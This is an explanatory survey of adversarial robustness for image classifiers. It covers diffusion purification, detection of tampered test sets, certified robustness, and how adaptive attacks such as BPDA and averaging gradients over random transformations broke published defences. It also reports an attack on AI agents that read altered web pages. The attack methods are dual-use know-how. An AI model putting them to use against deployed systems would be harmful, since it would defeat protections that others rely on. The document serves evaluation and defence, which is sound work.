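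JPEG compression is slightly harder to attack because it rounds numbers, which makes its gradient zero almost everywhere. The attacker can compress the image normally but compute the gradient as if compression had changed nothing. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), this approximation works well for filters and compression because their output stays close to their input.

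*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) reports how much less effective such defences are when the attacker knows about them. It tested AI agents on 60 web pages containing altered content. With JPEG compression, accuracy fell from 40.0% under an attack that ignored the compression to 8.3% under one that took it into account. With added random noise, accuracy fell from 39.6% to 12.1%. The sample is small, but the drops are much too large to be chance.

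### Purification with diffusion models

Diffusion purification adds noise to an image and then uses an image generator to remove it:

1. Choose a noise level v between 0 and 1 and mix the image x with Gaussian noise z, giving √(1 − v) · x + √v · z.
2. Use a diffusion model, which has learned to predict the noise in noisy photographs, to remove a little of it.
3. Repeat step 2 until the model has removed all the noise it expects.
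4. Classify the result.

The hope is that the noise drowns out the perturbation and that the model, trained on ordinary photographs, doesn't restore it. Diffusion models usually work with pixel values between −1 and 1, so at v = 0.1 the noise has a standard deviation of about 40/255 of the full pixel range, five times a perturbation limit of 8/255.

However, because the noise is random and the perturbation isn't, the noise hides the perturbation in each pixel without erasing the overall pattern. At this noise level, a perturbation that uses the full budget on all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image is still about ten times as long as the typical noise along its direction. More noise would hide the perturbation better but would also destroy more of the picture. *DiffAttack* (2023) found that clean accuracy fell as more noise was added, and that a moderate amount gave the best robust accuracy.

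An attacker who wants to get past the purifier needs the gradient of the whole process, including dozens of denoising steps, which can take more memory than a computer has. The developers of DiffPure, the best-known purifier, used a numerical shortcut called the adjoint method. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, found that its gradients made for weak attacks. They computed gradients through a shorter process with fewer denoising steps, averaged them over 20 random draws of noise, and took 200 PGD steps. They then tested the resulting images on the full purifier. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was much lower:

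| Purifier | Under the earlier attack | Under Lee and Kim's attack |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 74.4% | 46.8% |
| GDMP | 75.6% | 24.1% |
| ADP | 66.9% | 33.5% |

The tests used only 512 images, but the standard error is about two points, far smaller than any of these drops. DiffPure's 46.8% is lower than the 53.1% that TRADES achieved through adversarial training in 2019.

AutoAttack was also too weak here, leaving DiffPure with 63.6% accuracy. Higher figures still appear in papers. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) compares its own method with a result of 71.29% for DiffPure under a version of AutoAttack for randomised defences. Weak tests may persist partly because strong ones take so much computation. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes an attack on a diffusion purifier that started from 64 images and took two days on two data-centre graphics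 processors. It reduced accuracy from 70.7% to about 20%.

Much of the protection that remains seems to come from randomness, because an attacker who can't predict the purifier's noise has trouble finding an effective direction in which to perturb the input. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) studied an attacker who knows the random numbers the purifier will use, and found that purifiers then showed little ability to remove perturbations.

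Newer purifiers do somewhat better. Nguyen and Ta (2026), in *NADD*, report 44.23% robust accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255, a record for purification, although they measured it with AutoAttack. The best adversarially trained network on RobustBench reaches 59.68% at the same budget. Smooth changes that aren't restricted to a small pixel limit are even harder to remove. *TARO* (2026) reports that an attack of this kind reduced the accuracy of two standard diffusion purifiers to 0.0% on CIFAR-10. The paper's own purifier did much better, but the attack was designed for the older purifiers.

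### Screening 10,000 test images

Even a detector that performs as reported produces mostly false alarms when few images are altered. Suppose 50 of 10,000 test images are altered, and the detector catches 95% of altered images and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It will raise about 48 true alarms (0.95 × 50) and about 498 false ones (0.05 × 9,950), so only about 9% of the flagged images will be altered.

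The false-alarm rate would have to fall below about 0.5%, with no loss of detection, for at least half of the alarms to be true. In practice, a stricter threshold also misses more altered images. Vashagh and Razavi-Far's detector caught 39% of attacks at a 5% false-alarm rate and 22% at a 1% rate. On this test set, that would mean about 19 true alarms and 498 false ones at the 5% rate, or 11 true and 100 false at the 1% rate.

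Published results can hide how many of a detector's alarms would be false when altered images are rare, because researchers often test detectors on equal numbers of clean and altered images, as in *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026). If a detector flags 95% of altered images and 2% of clean ones, about 98% of its alarms are correct in a balanced test, but only about 19% are correct when 50 images in 10,000 are altered.

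An evaluator could instead check whether the whole test set looks altered. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares a batch of images with a clean reference set by how spread out the classifier's internal features are and how much those features vary when noise is added to the images. It sets the threshold by repeatedly shuffling the two sets together and measuring how large a difference arises by chance. When every image is altered, this works much better than the set-level test from 2017. With changes of up to 4/255 and batches of only 10 images, it detected an ordinary attack in every trial and, in 82% of trials, an attack designed to evade it.

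The method is unreliable when only a few images are altered. In batches of 1,000, it raised an alarm 96% of the time when 10% of the images were altered, 40% when 5% were, and 7% when 1% were. The last result is hardly better than chance, because the false-alarm rate was set at 5%. Fifty altered images in 10,000 would be an even smaller share, 0.5%. Detecting half the share of altered images equally well requires about four times as much data, including a larger reference set. An evaluator with that many trusted images from the right source could label them and use them as the test set instead.

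### Stored test sets and live systems

An attacker can keep sending inputs to a live system until one gets through, so some defences look for runs of similar queries. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) reports that an attack designed to evade such a detector succeeded only by adding a lot of noise. These defences can't help with a stored test set, because the tamperer may have done all the searching for effective inputs elsewhere.

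In other ways, the evaluator of a stored test set has the advantage. The tamperer has to finish before the evaluator chooses a detector, and the evaluator can use several detectors without revealing which. Detection rates for attackers who ignore the detector are therefore more relevant here than for a live system. But secrecy offers limited protection against a tamperer who prepares for well-known detector designs. Carlini and Wagner attacked several detectors by altering images to fool substitutes trained on different data. On handwritten digits, up to 98% of the altered images also got past the real detector.

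The evaluator also has time to check the flagged images by hand. At ten seconds each, the 545 or so images would take one person about an hour and a half. Small changes are easy to miss, though, so that person also needs the original files or trustworthy hashes to compare the images with.

Deleting the flagged images can distort the score more than the tampering did, because detectors that measure uncertainty tend to flag images that the model gets wrong. Suppose a model is 94% accurate on a test set of 10,000 images, but only 70% accurate on the 498 unaltered images that the detector wrongly flags. Deleting those 498 images raises the score to about 95.3%, an increase of 1.3 points, whereas altering 50 images can change it by at most 0.5 points. Restoring the original files avoids this bias because it leaves the wrongly flagged images unchanged.

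Cleaning the whole test set has a similar drawback. In the web-page experiments, JPEG compression lowered accuracy on unaltered pages by 3.0 points, while 50 altered images in 10,000 could change a score by at most 0.5 points. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* found that purification more often smooths a perturbation than reverses it, so it doesn't reliably recover the original image. A score on cleaned images measures the classifier and the cleaner together, which is appropriate only if both will be used later. Otherwise, the evaluator can clean a copy of the test set, see which predictions change, and check those images against their originals before scoring the model on uncleaned images.

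## What can be proved about a model's resistance to small changes?

A defence that survives today's attacks may fail against a better one, as several purifiers did. For some models, an evaluator can settle the matter by proving that no attack within the budget works. Such a proof is called a certificate. It covers one input x and one budget ε, and it establishes that

f(x + δ) = f(x) for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

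A model's certified accuracy is the share of test images that it classifies correctly and for which the evaluator has a certificate at ε. The true robust accuracy lies between this figure, which may be too low because a proof can fail on an image that is in fact robust, and the accuracy measured under attack, which may be too high.

Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, report both accuracy under attack and certified accuracy for a CIFAR-10 network trained to be easy to certify. At ε = 8/255, the network's accuracy under AutoAttack was 36.69%, and a verifier (a program that searches for proofs) certified 35.84%, so its true robust accuracy is known to within one percentage point. An adversarially trained network of the same design kept 41.99% accuracy under AutoAttack, but the verifier could not certify any of the first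 ten images within 1,000 seconds each. With only ten images tested, the certifiable share could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. Still, almost all the evidence for the 41.99% figure is that attacks failed.

Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, point out that a single adversarial example inside the certified region refutes a certificate. A robust accuracy of 42%, by contrast, already reflects many successful attacks, so one more barely changes it.

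### Passing intervals through a network

To certify an image, a verifier has to show that the correct class's score stays above every rival's for all allowed changes. Interval bound propagation does this by computing a lowest and highest possible value for every number in the network. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) explains that, for a linear layer, the method multiplies the centres of the intervals by the weights as usual, and the half-widths by the absolute values of the weights.

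Take a network with two inputs, x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.3, and let ε = 0.1. The hidden layer has two units, each with a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The output is the score for "frog" minus the score for "truck".

| Quantity | Centre | Half-width | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| x₂ | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 to 0.4 |
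| h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 to 1.0 |
| h₁ + h₂ − 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.1 to 0.7 |

The last interval includes negative values, so the method can't certify "frog", even though the input is robust. The unit h₁ reaches its minimum only when x₂ is 0.4, and h₂ only when x₂ is 0.2, so they can't both be at their lowest. Since x₁ never falls below x₂, the output is 2x₁ − 0.7, which is at least 0.1. The interval method certifies this input for budgets below 0.075, half the true limit of 0.15.

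An exact verifier tracks such dependencies. Each ReLU either passes its input on or outputs zero. Once the verifier fixes which of these each ReLU does, the network is linear and a solver can find the true minimum for that case. The example has only one case to check, but 50 units that could go either way could give over 10¹⁵ cases. In the certification tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) note that the exact problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so no known method is fast in every case. The verifier that Melis and colleagues used starts with linear bounds, which are tighter than intervals, and splits units into cases only where those bounds are inconclusive.

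Intervals widen from layer to layer, and in an ordinary deep network they soon become too wide to prove anything. Developers therefore train networks to keep them narrow, by computing the loss with the gap between the correct class and each rival set to its lower bound. This loss is an upper bound on the true worst-case loss, whereas adversarial training uses a lower bound. Oddly, training with tighter bounds than intervals tends to give worse networks, perhaps because they make the loss harder to minimise.

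Melis and colleagues combined the two approaches by training a network to match an adversarially trained teacher on attacked images while keeping its intervals narrow. On TinyImageNet, reducing the weight on the interval loss raised clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then fell sharply.

### From a score gap to a safe distance

A second approach limits how fast a network's scores can change as its input changes. A function has Lipschitz constant L if changing its input by r never changes its output by more than Lr. Here the output is the network's list of class scores, and both changes are measured in the ℓ2 norm.

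Suppose the top class leads its nearest rival by a margin M. If the list of scores moves by a length s, the fastest way to close the gap is to lower the top score by s/√2 and raise the rival's by s/√2, which narrows it by √2·s. A perturbation δ moves the list by at most L‖δ‖₂, so it narrows the gap by at most √2·L‖δ‖₂. The prediction therefore can't change as long as

‖δ‖₂ < M / (√2·L).

With L = 1 and top scores of 0.9 and 0.4, the certified radius is 0.5/√2 ≈ 0.35. When changes to both the input and the scores are measured in ℓ∞, the denominator is 2L instead of √2L, which gives the rule Tao and colleagues used for their ℓ∞-dist nets.

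A large margin proves little about a model's resistance to small changes unless its Lipschitz constant, L, is small. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on a CIFAR-10 photograph. An ordinary ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2, but its decision boundary was only about 0.07 from the photograph. A network with L = 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24, which requires a margin of only 0.34.

Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives an upper limit on L. If each of 20 layers can double the size of a change, the limit is about a million and the certified radius is practically zero. Developers therefore build networks from layers with a constant of 1, often using orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without stretching it. They can penalise weight matrices that aren't orthogonal, though this makes them only approximately orthogonal. They can also compute the weights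 with a formula that always gives an orthogonal matrix, or restrict training steps to orthogonal matrices.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scales the last approach to two billion parameters. It replaces convolutions, which combine neighbouring pixels, with shifts of the features, which preserve lengths exactly. Computing a certificate takes one pass through the trained network. The attention layers in standard transformers have no finite Lipschitz constant, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

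### Voting over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing requires no knowledge of how the classifier works internally. It makes many copies of an image, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, classifies each copy, and returns the most common answer. The certificate applies to this voting procedure, called the smoothed classifier, not to the original network.

Let pA be the probability that a noisy copy gets the top class, A, and pB the probability that it gets the runner-up, B. If an attacker shifts the image by a length r, the whole cloud of noisy copies shifts with it, and fewer of them may land in the region that the network labels A. Nobody knows the shape of that region. But for a given pA, the attacker gains most when its boundary is flat and perpendicular to the shift, as in the earlier relation between noise and distance. Such a boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(pA)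 from the image, so after the shift the probability of A is still at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ).

By the same argument, the probability of B is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/σ). Class A wins as long as its lower limit exceeds B's upper limit, which means that

r < σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

With σ = 0.25, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, Φ⁻¹(pA) is 2.326 and Φ⁻¹(pB) is −2.326, so the radius is 0.125 × 4.652 ≈ 0.58. Brau and colleagues show that this is also a Lipschitz certificate, because Φ⁻¹ of each class's probability changes at a rate of at most 1/σ.

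The evaluator can't observe pA and has to estimate it from a sample. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) used 10,000 noisy copies per image and allowed a 0.1% chance of a false certificate. If 9,900 of the copies get class A, the evaluator can be 99.9% confident only that pA is at least 0.9865. If pB is taken to be at most 1 − pA, the radius then falls from 0.58 to 0.55. Even a unanimous vote certifies a radius of only 0.80, and a unanimous vote of a million copies only 1.09.

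More noise allows larger radii but makes the pictures harder to classify. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) reports that varying the noise level gives strong results at both small and large radii, which a fixed level can't match. Most recent systems also use a diffusion model to remove the noise from each copy before classifying it. This resembles diffusion purification, but here the vote provides a proof that holds against every attack within the radius. Hedayatnia and colleagues improved the classifier by training it on the noise that the denoiser handled worst.

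### How much can researchers certify?

Melis and colleagues' June 2026 figures allow a direct comparison for ℓ∞ changes. The last two columns are for the adversarially trained teachers, which the verifier could hardly certify.

| Data set and budget | Clean | Certified | AutoAttack | Teacher, clean | Teacher, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.21% | 65.08% | 68.39% | 88.67% | 72.41% |
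| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 53.69% | 35.84% | 36.69% | 73.55% | 41.99% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 40.06% | 28.19% | 31.14% | 46.78% | 33.16% |

At 8/255, making the network certifiable lowered its clean accuracy by nearly 20 points but its accuracy under attack by only about five. The highest certified accuracy that Melis and colleagues list for this perturbation size is 40.39%, from a specialised Lipschitz design called SortNet. The best accuracy measured under attack is about 75%, from 2025. Much of this gap comes from differences in network size and training data, since the teacher, a small seven-layer network, reaches only 42% under attack.

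Lipschitz networks and smoothing do best against ℓ2 changes, according to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026). The LipNeXt figures below are from January 2026, and Hedayatnia and colleagues' smoothing figures are from September 2025.

| Data set | Method | ℓ2 budget | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
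| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 0.42 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Smoothing | 0.50 | 75.2% | 62.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Smoothing | 1.00 | 75.2% | 46.6% |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 1.00 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| ImageNet | Smoothing | 1.00 | 79% | 64% |
| ImageNet | Smoothing | 3.00 | 68% | 29% |

Smoothing has a clear lead on ImageNet at a budget of 1. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the smoothed system used a large pretrained classifier and a diffusion model with 552 million parameters. Its ImageNet results also come from only 100 images, so each has a standard error of four or five percentage points. Attack-based accuracies for the same networks and ℓ2 budgets are hard to find, so it is unclear how much of the missing accuracy is due to real adversarial examples and how much to loose proofs.

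An ℓ2 certificate also covers some ℓ∞ changes. On CIFAR-10, changing every value by 2/255 gives an ℓ2 length of 0.43, so the 62.8% accuracy that smoothing certifies at a radius of 0.50 also holds for an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255. Interval training reaches 65.08% at the same budget, but the smoothing figure comes from only 500 images, too few to tell which method is better. The conversion works less well at larger budgets. On an ImageNet photograph with 150,528 values, the usual ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 corresponds to an ℓ2 length of 6.1, twice the largest radius in the table, so there is no certified result here to compare with the best attack-based accuracy at that budget, 59.68%.

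### Where the guarantees stop

Each certificate covers one kind of change up to a given radius. A certificate for changes in pixel values doesn't cover fog, a rotated picture or a large sticker unless the resulting change falls within that radius.

The computation required limits smoothing in particular. Certifying all of CIFAR-10's test images with 10,000 copies of each takes 100 million classifications, plus the denoising. Hu and colleagues note that most studies therefore test at most 1,000 images. They also consider a false-certificate rate of up to 0.1% too high for security-critical uses. That rate matters much less for estimating a test score, because it would add at most about 0.1 percentage points to the score on average.

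Lipschitz certificates are deterministic in theory, but the proofs apply to exact real numbers, whereas computers round, and programs can contain mistakes. Brau and colleagues describe how a formal check of the software for GloRo, a well-known method, found exploitable flaws. In one demonstration, the software certified a model as robust on 98.42% of handwritten digits at an ℓ2 budget of 1.58, although adversarial examples within that budget were common.

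A more ordinary error comes from the power method, a standard way of estimating how much a layer can stretch its input. The estimate approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes L too small and the certified radius too large. If the true L is 1 and the estimate is 0.8, the program overstates every radius by 25%. Other methods approach the value from above, so stopping them early does not overstate the radius.

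Even a valid certificate proves only that a prediction is stable. If the network confidently classifies an image of a frog as a truck, the certificate guarantees that it will classify every nearby image as a truck too. Certified accuracy excludes such cases by comparing predictions with the recorded labels, so it depends on those labels as much as clean accuracy does.

### Using certificates on altered test data

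A certificate is useful to a tester who suspects tampering, even when the certified prediction is wrong. Suppose someone has changed an image x into x′, moving it by at most ε. If the model's prediction on x′ has a certificate of radius ε, then x lies inside the certified region, so the model must give x the same label. The tester therefore learns the model's prediction on the original image without having that image.

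Certificates of radius ε, computed on a possibly altered test set, put bounds on the model's accuracy on the original set. Suppose that, out of 10,000 possibly altered images, the model is certifiably right on 6,000 and certifiably wrong on 1,500, and the other 2,500 have no certificate. Its accuracy on the originals must then be between 60% and 85%, whichever changes the tamperer made. This assumes that the labels are intact and that no change exceeded ε. The bounds don't show that the model is robust around the originals. That would require certificates of radius 2ε, which would cover every image within ε of each original.

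Tao and colleagues calculated the limits in the other direction, from clean images to altered ones. Their ℓ∞-dist net scored 56.66% on unaltered CIFAR-10 images. No tampering within 8/255 could move its score below 32.79% or above 83.86%, and the attacks they tried lowered it to 37.24% and raised it to 77.06%. The upper limit follows from the guarantee that at least 37% of the network's errors would remain errors under such tampering. The 51-point range is too wide to rank models, but the upper limit rules out using such tampering to get this network past a 90% pass mark.

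Jung and Szyller's experiments suggest that errors learned from bad labels may have much weaker certificates. They mislabeled 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, chosen from near the decision boundary, and trained networks on the result. Then they tried to restore the right answer on images whose wrong label a network had learned, using small changes, as someone hiding errors would. They never succeeded inside a certified radius, as the theory requires. But for a network trained with interval and linear bounds, the average certified radius of these images was 0.009, or about 2.3/255, compared with 0.046 for regular images. With changes of up to 8/255, they restored the right answer on 32% of these images.

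Testers usually receive a finished model that was not designed to be certifiable. Smoothing is then the main option because it needs only the model's outputs, but the resulting guarantees apply to the smoothed classifier rather than the original model. The certified radius must also be large enough to cover the tampering. Changing each value in a CIFAR-10 image by up to 8/255 can move the image by an ℓ2 distance of 1.74, and even at a radius of 1.00, Hedayatnia and colleagues could certify correct outputs for fewer than half of the images.

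## When can a reported robust accuracy be trusted?

Robust accuracy measured by attack is an upper limit on the true figure, because a better attack can find more errors but can't undo those already found. If a model's reported figure is 60% and the altered images still fit their labels, the true figure for this test set is at most 60% and could be zero. A higher reported figure can therefore come from a weaker attack as well as from a better model. Evaluators can tighten the limit by running several attacks and counting an image as robust only if all of them fail. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) recommends this method, and AutoAttack uses it.

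Models that make random choices need an extra rule so that chance errors are not counted as successful attacks. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes a defence so noisy that it misclassified even unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time. At a 5% error rate, submitting the same image 45 times gives an attacker a 90% chance of at least one error. Athalye and colleagues sometimes counted an attack as successful only if the model misclassified the altered image ten times out of ten.

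### How a defence can hide its gradient

Attacks often fail because of gradient masking, which hides the gradient without removing the adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for defences whose design makes gradient masking unavoidable, and they describe three causes. Some defences include a step such as rounding, whose gradient is zero or doesn't exist. Some make random choices, so the gradient from one run is unreliable for the next. Others run so many computations in a row that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or becomes enormous.

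Thermometer encoding, a 2018 defence, shows how rounding can hide a gradient. Its designers wanted to make networks less linear, since Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed linearity for adversarial examples. The encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000 because it exceeds the first six thresholds, 0.1 to 0.6. Raising the pixel to 0.69 leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient with respect to that pixel is zero. Just above 0.7 the seventh digit jumps from 0 to 1, and the gradient is undefined at the jump. Ordinary PGD uses the gradient to decide how to change each pixel, so it gets no usable direction here.

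The designers knew this and built a special attack that worked on the digits. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to about 8/255, an encoded network kept 50% accuracy under this attack. An encoded network that had also been trained against the attack kept 80%, far more than any other defence of the time.

Athalye and colleagues computed the network's answer with the real encoding, but computed the gradient as if each digit were a ramp, max(x − k/10, 0) for the k-th threshold. At 0.66, the first six ramps rise with the pixel value and the other four stay at zero, so the attacker can add up the network's gradients for the first six digits and use the sum as the pixel's gradient. This gradient is approximate, but accurate enough over many steps. The technique is called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), and the method for attacking JPEG compression is its simplest case.

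The new attack reduced the first network's accuracy from 50% to 0% and the second's from 80% to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding kept 47% accuracy, so the encoding had made the second network less robust. The only adversarial examples in that network's training came from the weak attack, and it hadn't learned to resist stronger ones.

### Warning signs

The original results for thermometer encoding already contained a warning. Adversarial examples made against a different network lowered the second network's accuracy to 67%, although the direct attack had left 80%. An attacker who can see the gradient is free to ignore it, so the best direct attack can't be worse than a transfer attack. Athalye and colleagues list five signs that an attack is failing for the wrong reason:

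- **One-step attacks beat iterative ones.** Extra steps should help, so the iterative attack is probably getting stuck.
- **Black-box attacks beat white-box ones.** The gradient is probably misleading the white-box attack.
- **An attack with no size limit fails on some images.** Without a limit, the attacker could replace a frog with a truck, so the search itself must be at fault.
- **Random search finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.** An evaluator can check this by trying 100,000 or more random changes within the budget.
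- **A much larger budget hardly raises the success rate.** More room should make errors easier to find.

All five checks are easy to run, but a defence can pass them and still be weak. Tramèr and colleagues found no clear warning sign in the original evaluation of one of the defences they broke, partly because that evaluation reported so few results.

### The studies that broke published defences

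Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. All nine had been presented as robust to white-box attacks, but without proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the researchers broke six of those completely and one partly.

One of the six fully broken defences resized and padded each image at random. Its designers reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack, which used a small set of fixed resizing patterns, and they dismissed an attack over many more patterns as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over fresh random patterns at each step, a technique called expectation over transformation, and reduced accuracy to 0%. They only partly broke another defence, which replaces each handwritten digit with a similar image from a generator and kept 55% accuracy. The two defences without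 obfuscated gradients both used adversarial training, and the claims for them held up.

Researchers then began to test their defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed with full knowledge of the defence. According to Tramèr and colleagues, almost no new defences were tested this way in 2017, about a third were in 2018, and nearly all were by 2020. The team attacked 13 recent defences from leading conferences and lowered the accuracy of every one well below the published figure, even though almost all had withstood their designers' own adaptive attacks.

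The attackers needed no new techniques. For each defence, they read the paper and the code, guessed which part was most likely to fail, wrote a loss function aimed at that part, and revised it when the attack didn't work. They kept each attack as close to plain gradient descent as they could, because a simple attack is easier to diagnose when it fails. Their attacks were consistently simpler than the ones the defences' designers had tried.

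One of the 13 defences, k-winners-take-all, is designed to mask gradients. Each layer keeps only its k largest activations and sets the others to zero, so a tiny change to the image can switch many neurons on or off. The loss looks like a series of small plateaus with sudden jumps between them, and the gradient describes only the current plateau. The k-winners-take-all paper reported 50.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to 8/255 for an adversarially trained network with this defence. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image at every step, which smoothed out the jumps. After 100 steps, accuracy was 0.16%.

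Another of the 13 was a detector that adds noise to an image and measures how the class scores change. It works on ordinary attacks because PGD makes the network abnormally confident in the wrong class, while minimum-norm attacks stop next to the decision boundary, where a little noise changes the predicted class. The designers reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks at 8/255.

Tramèr and colleagues looked for altered images that were not unusual in either way. They picked an ordinary image from another class and changed the input until its class scores matched that image's scores. The resulting images always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of them. When the attack also averaged over the noise, the detector caught none. The detector's designers had tried averaging too, but with a loss that still rewarded excessive confidence, so their attack kept producing images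 the detector could recognise.

Tramèr and colleagues chose the 13 defences to illustrate different ideas rather than at random, so the results don't show what share of all published defences would fail. But they settled on the list before they knew which attacks would work, and the designers of 12 of the defences acknowledged that the attacks were effective (the designers of the 13th didn't reply). Surviving an adaptive attack by its own designers therefore seems to be weak evidence that a defence is robust, even when they make the attack in good faith.

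### A fixed test and its entry rules

Adaptive attacks take skill and time, and two teams may get very different results when attacking the same defence. Researchers therefore also adopted AutoAttack as a fixed test that anyone can repeat. RobustBench applies it to every model on its leaderboard, with the same limit on perturbation size within each category.

RobustBench also has rules that exclude defences for which a fixed test is likely to be inaccurate. A model must have gradients that are generally non-zero, give the same answer every time it sees the same input, and run no optimisation loop while classifying. These rules correspond closely to the three causes of obfuscated gradients. An AutoAttack score is much less informative for a defence that breaks the rules, such as the diffusion purifiers that Lee and Kim attacked.

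### The same attack in two software libraries

An evaluator who picks a good attack may still use a weak implementation of it. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony et al., 2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks on nine models, five for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet. Each attack could use at most 2,000 forward and backward passes through the model per image.

They score each attack by how close it comes to the best results that any of the attacks achieved. For every image, they record the smallest change with which the attack caused an error. This gives a curve of robust accuracy against the budget, and a stronger attack has less area under its curve. They also draw a best-known curve, using the smallest change that any attack found for each image. The "optimality" of an attack on one model is then

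(A₀ − A) / (A₀ − A*),

where A is the area under the attack's curve, A* is the area under the best-known curve, and A₀ is the area if the attack never succeeded. All three areas stop at the budget where the best-known curve reaches zero. An attack that matches the best result on every image scores 100%, and one that finds nothing in this range scores 0%.

Suppose a model classifies four images correctly and the smallest known changes that fool it are 2, 5, 9 and 20 levels. The areas only cover changes of up to 20 levels, so A₀ is 20. A* is the average of the four distances, which is 9. Another attack needs 4, 5 and 13 levels for the first three images and fails on the fourth. The failure counts as 20, so the attack's area is (4 + 5 + 13 + 20) / 4 = 10.5. Its optimality is (20 − 10.5) / (20 − 9), or about 86%. The overall score is the average optimality across the models.

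The score of APGD, the self-adjusting version of PGD in AutoAttack, depended heavily on which implementation was used. Cinà and colleagues tested a version for the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes. On CIFAR-10 it scored 90.9% in its developers' own code and 26% in the public library ART. The main difference they found was that ART by default started the search five times at each budget, while the original code started it once. Since APGD works at a fixed budget, the benchmark had to run it repeatedly at different budgets to find the smallest successful change, and the extra starts used up the allowed passes before the benchmark reached small budgets.

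That makes the drop less alarming. The ART version still fooled the models on 98.8% of the images, though often only with large changes. An evaluator who tests at one budget and has no limit on passes might benefit from the extra starts. The original code also isn't always the safer choice. On ImageNet with an ℓ∞ limit, the developers' version of APGD scored 39.1%, while the version in the AdvLib library scored 97%. AdvLib used the DLR loss by default, and the original used cross-entropy.

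The scores are relative to the attacks in the pool, so an adversarial example that all of them missed has no effect. The limit on passes is also better for comparing attacks than for judging a model. Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence isn't more robust just because an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one. Someone testing a model should keep adding steps and restarts until its accuracy stops falling.

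### What one budget leaves out

Most leaderboards rank models at a single perturbation budget. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) ran AutoAttack on 30 models at ten budgets. When they varied the ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10, 17 of 20 models moved by at least five places in the ranking. One model led another by 12 points at the usual budget but fell behind it at larger ones. Some of the smaller moves are probably noise, because the tests used 1,000 images and several models were within a point or two of each other.

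The ranking also depends on the norm. The CIFAR-10 model that came first for ℓ∞ changes, averaged over all budgets, was in the bottom half for each of the other three norms. Its developers had trained it against ℓ∞ attacks.

Scionis and colleagues also built combinations of minimum-norm attacks and compared them with AutoAttack on 13 models that they hadn't used to choose the combinations. At the usual ℓ2 budgets, their largest combination lowered robust accuracy by 1.5 points more than AutoAttack did on average, and by 4.8 points more on one ImageNet model. At the usual ℓ∞ budgets, AutoAttack was stronger by 0.2 points on average. Standard ℓ∞ scores for ordinary adversarially trained models therefore seem fairly reliable, at least when checked against other known gradient attacks. The new combinations contain no black-box attacks, so they could badly overestimate the robustness of a model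 that masks its gradients.

An evaluator can save computation when comparing a new model with an established one. If a quick attack on the new model already gives a lower accuracy curve than a thorough attack on the old one, the evaluator can reject the new model, because further attacks can only lower its curve. The comparison shows that the new model does worse against the attacks tried so far. It doesn't prove that the model is less robust, because the old model's curve is also an upper limit, and a better attack could lower it too.

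Two networks can have similar robust accuracy at one perturbation budget and very different robust accuracy at another. In a small experiment, *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) compared two networks adversarially trained to classify small pictures of clothing, one with changes of up to 0.1 per pixel and the other with changes of up to 0.2. Under PGD with a budget of 0.1, their accuracies were 72.98% and 75.26%. With a budget of 0.2, they were 8.35% and 68.24%.

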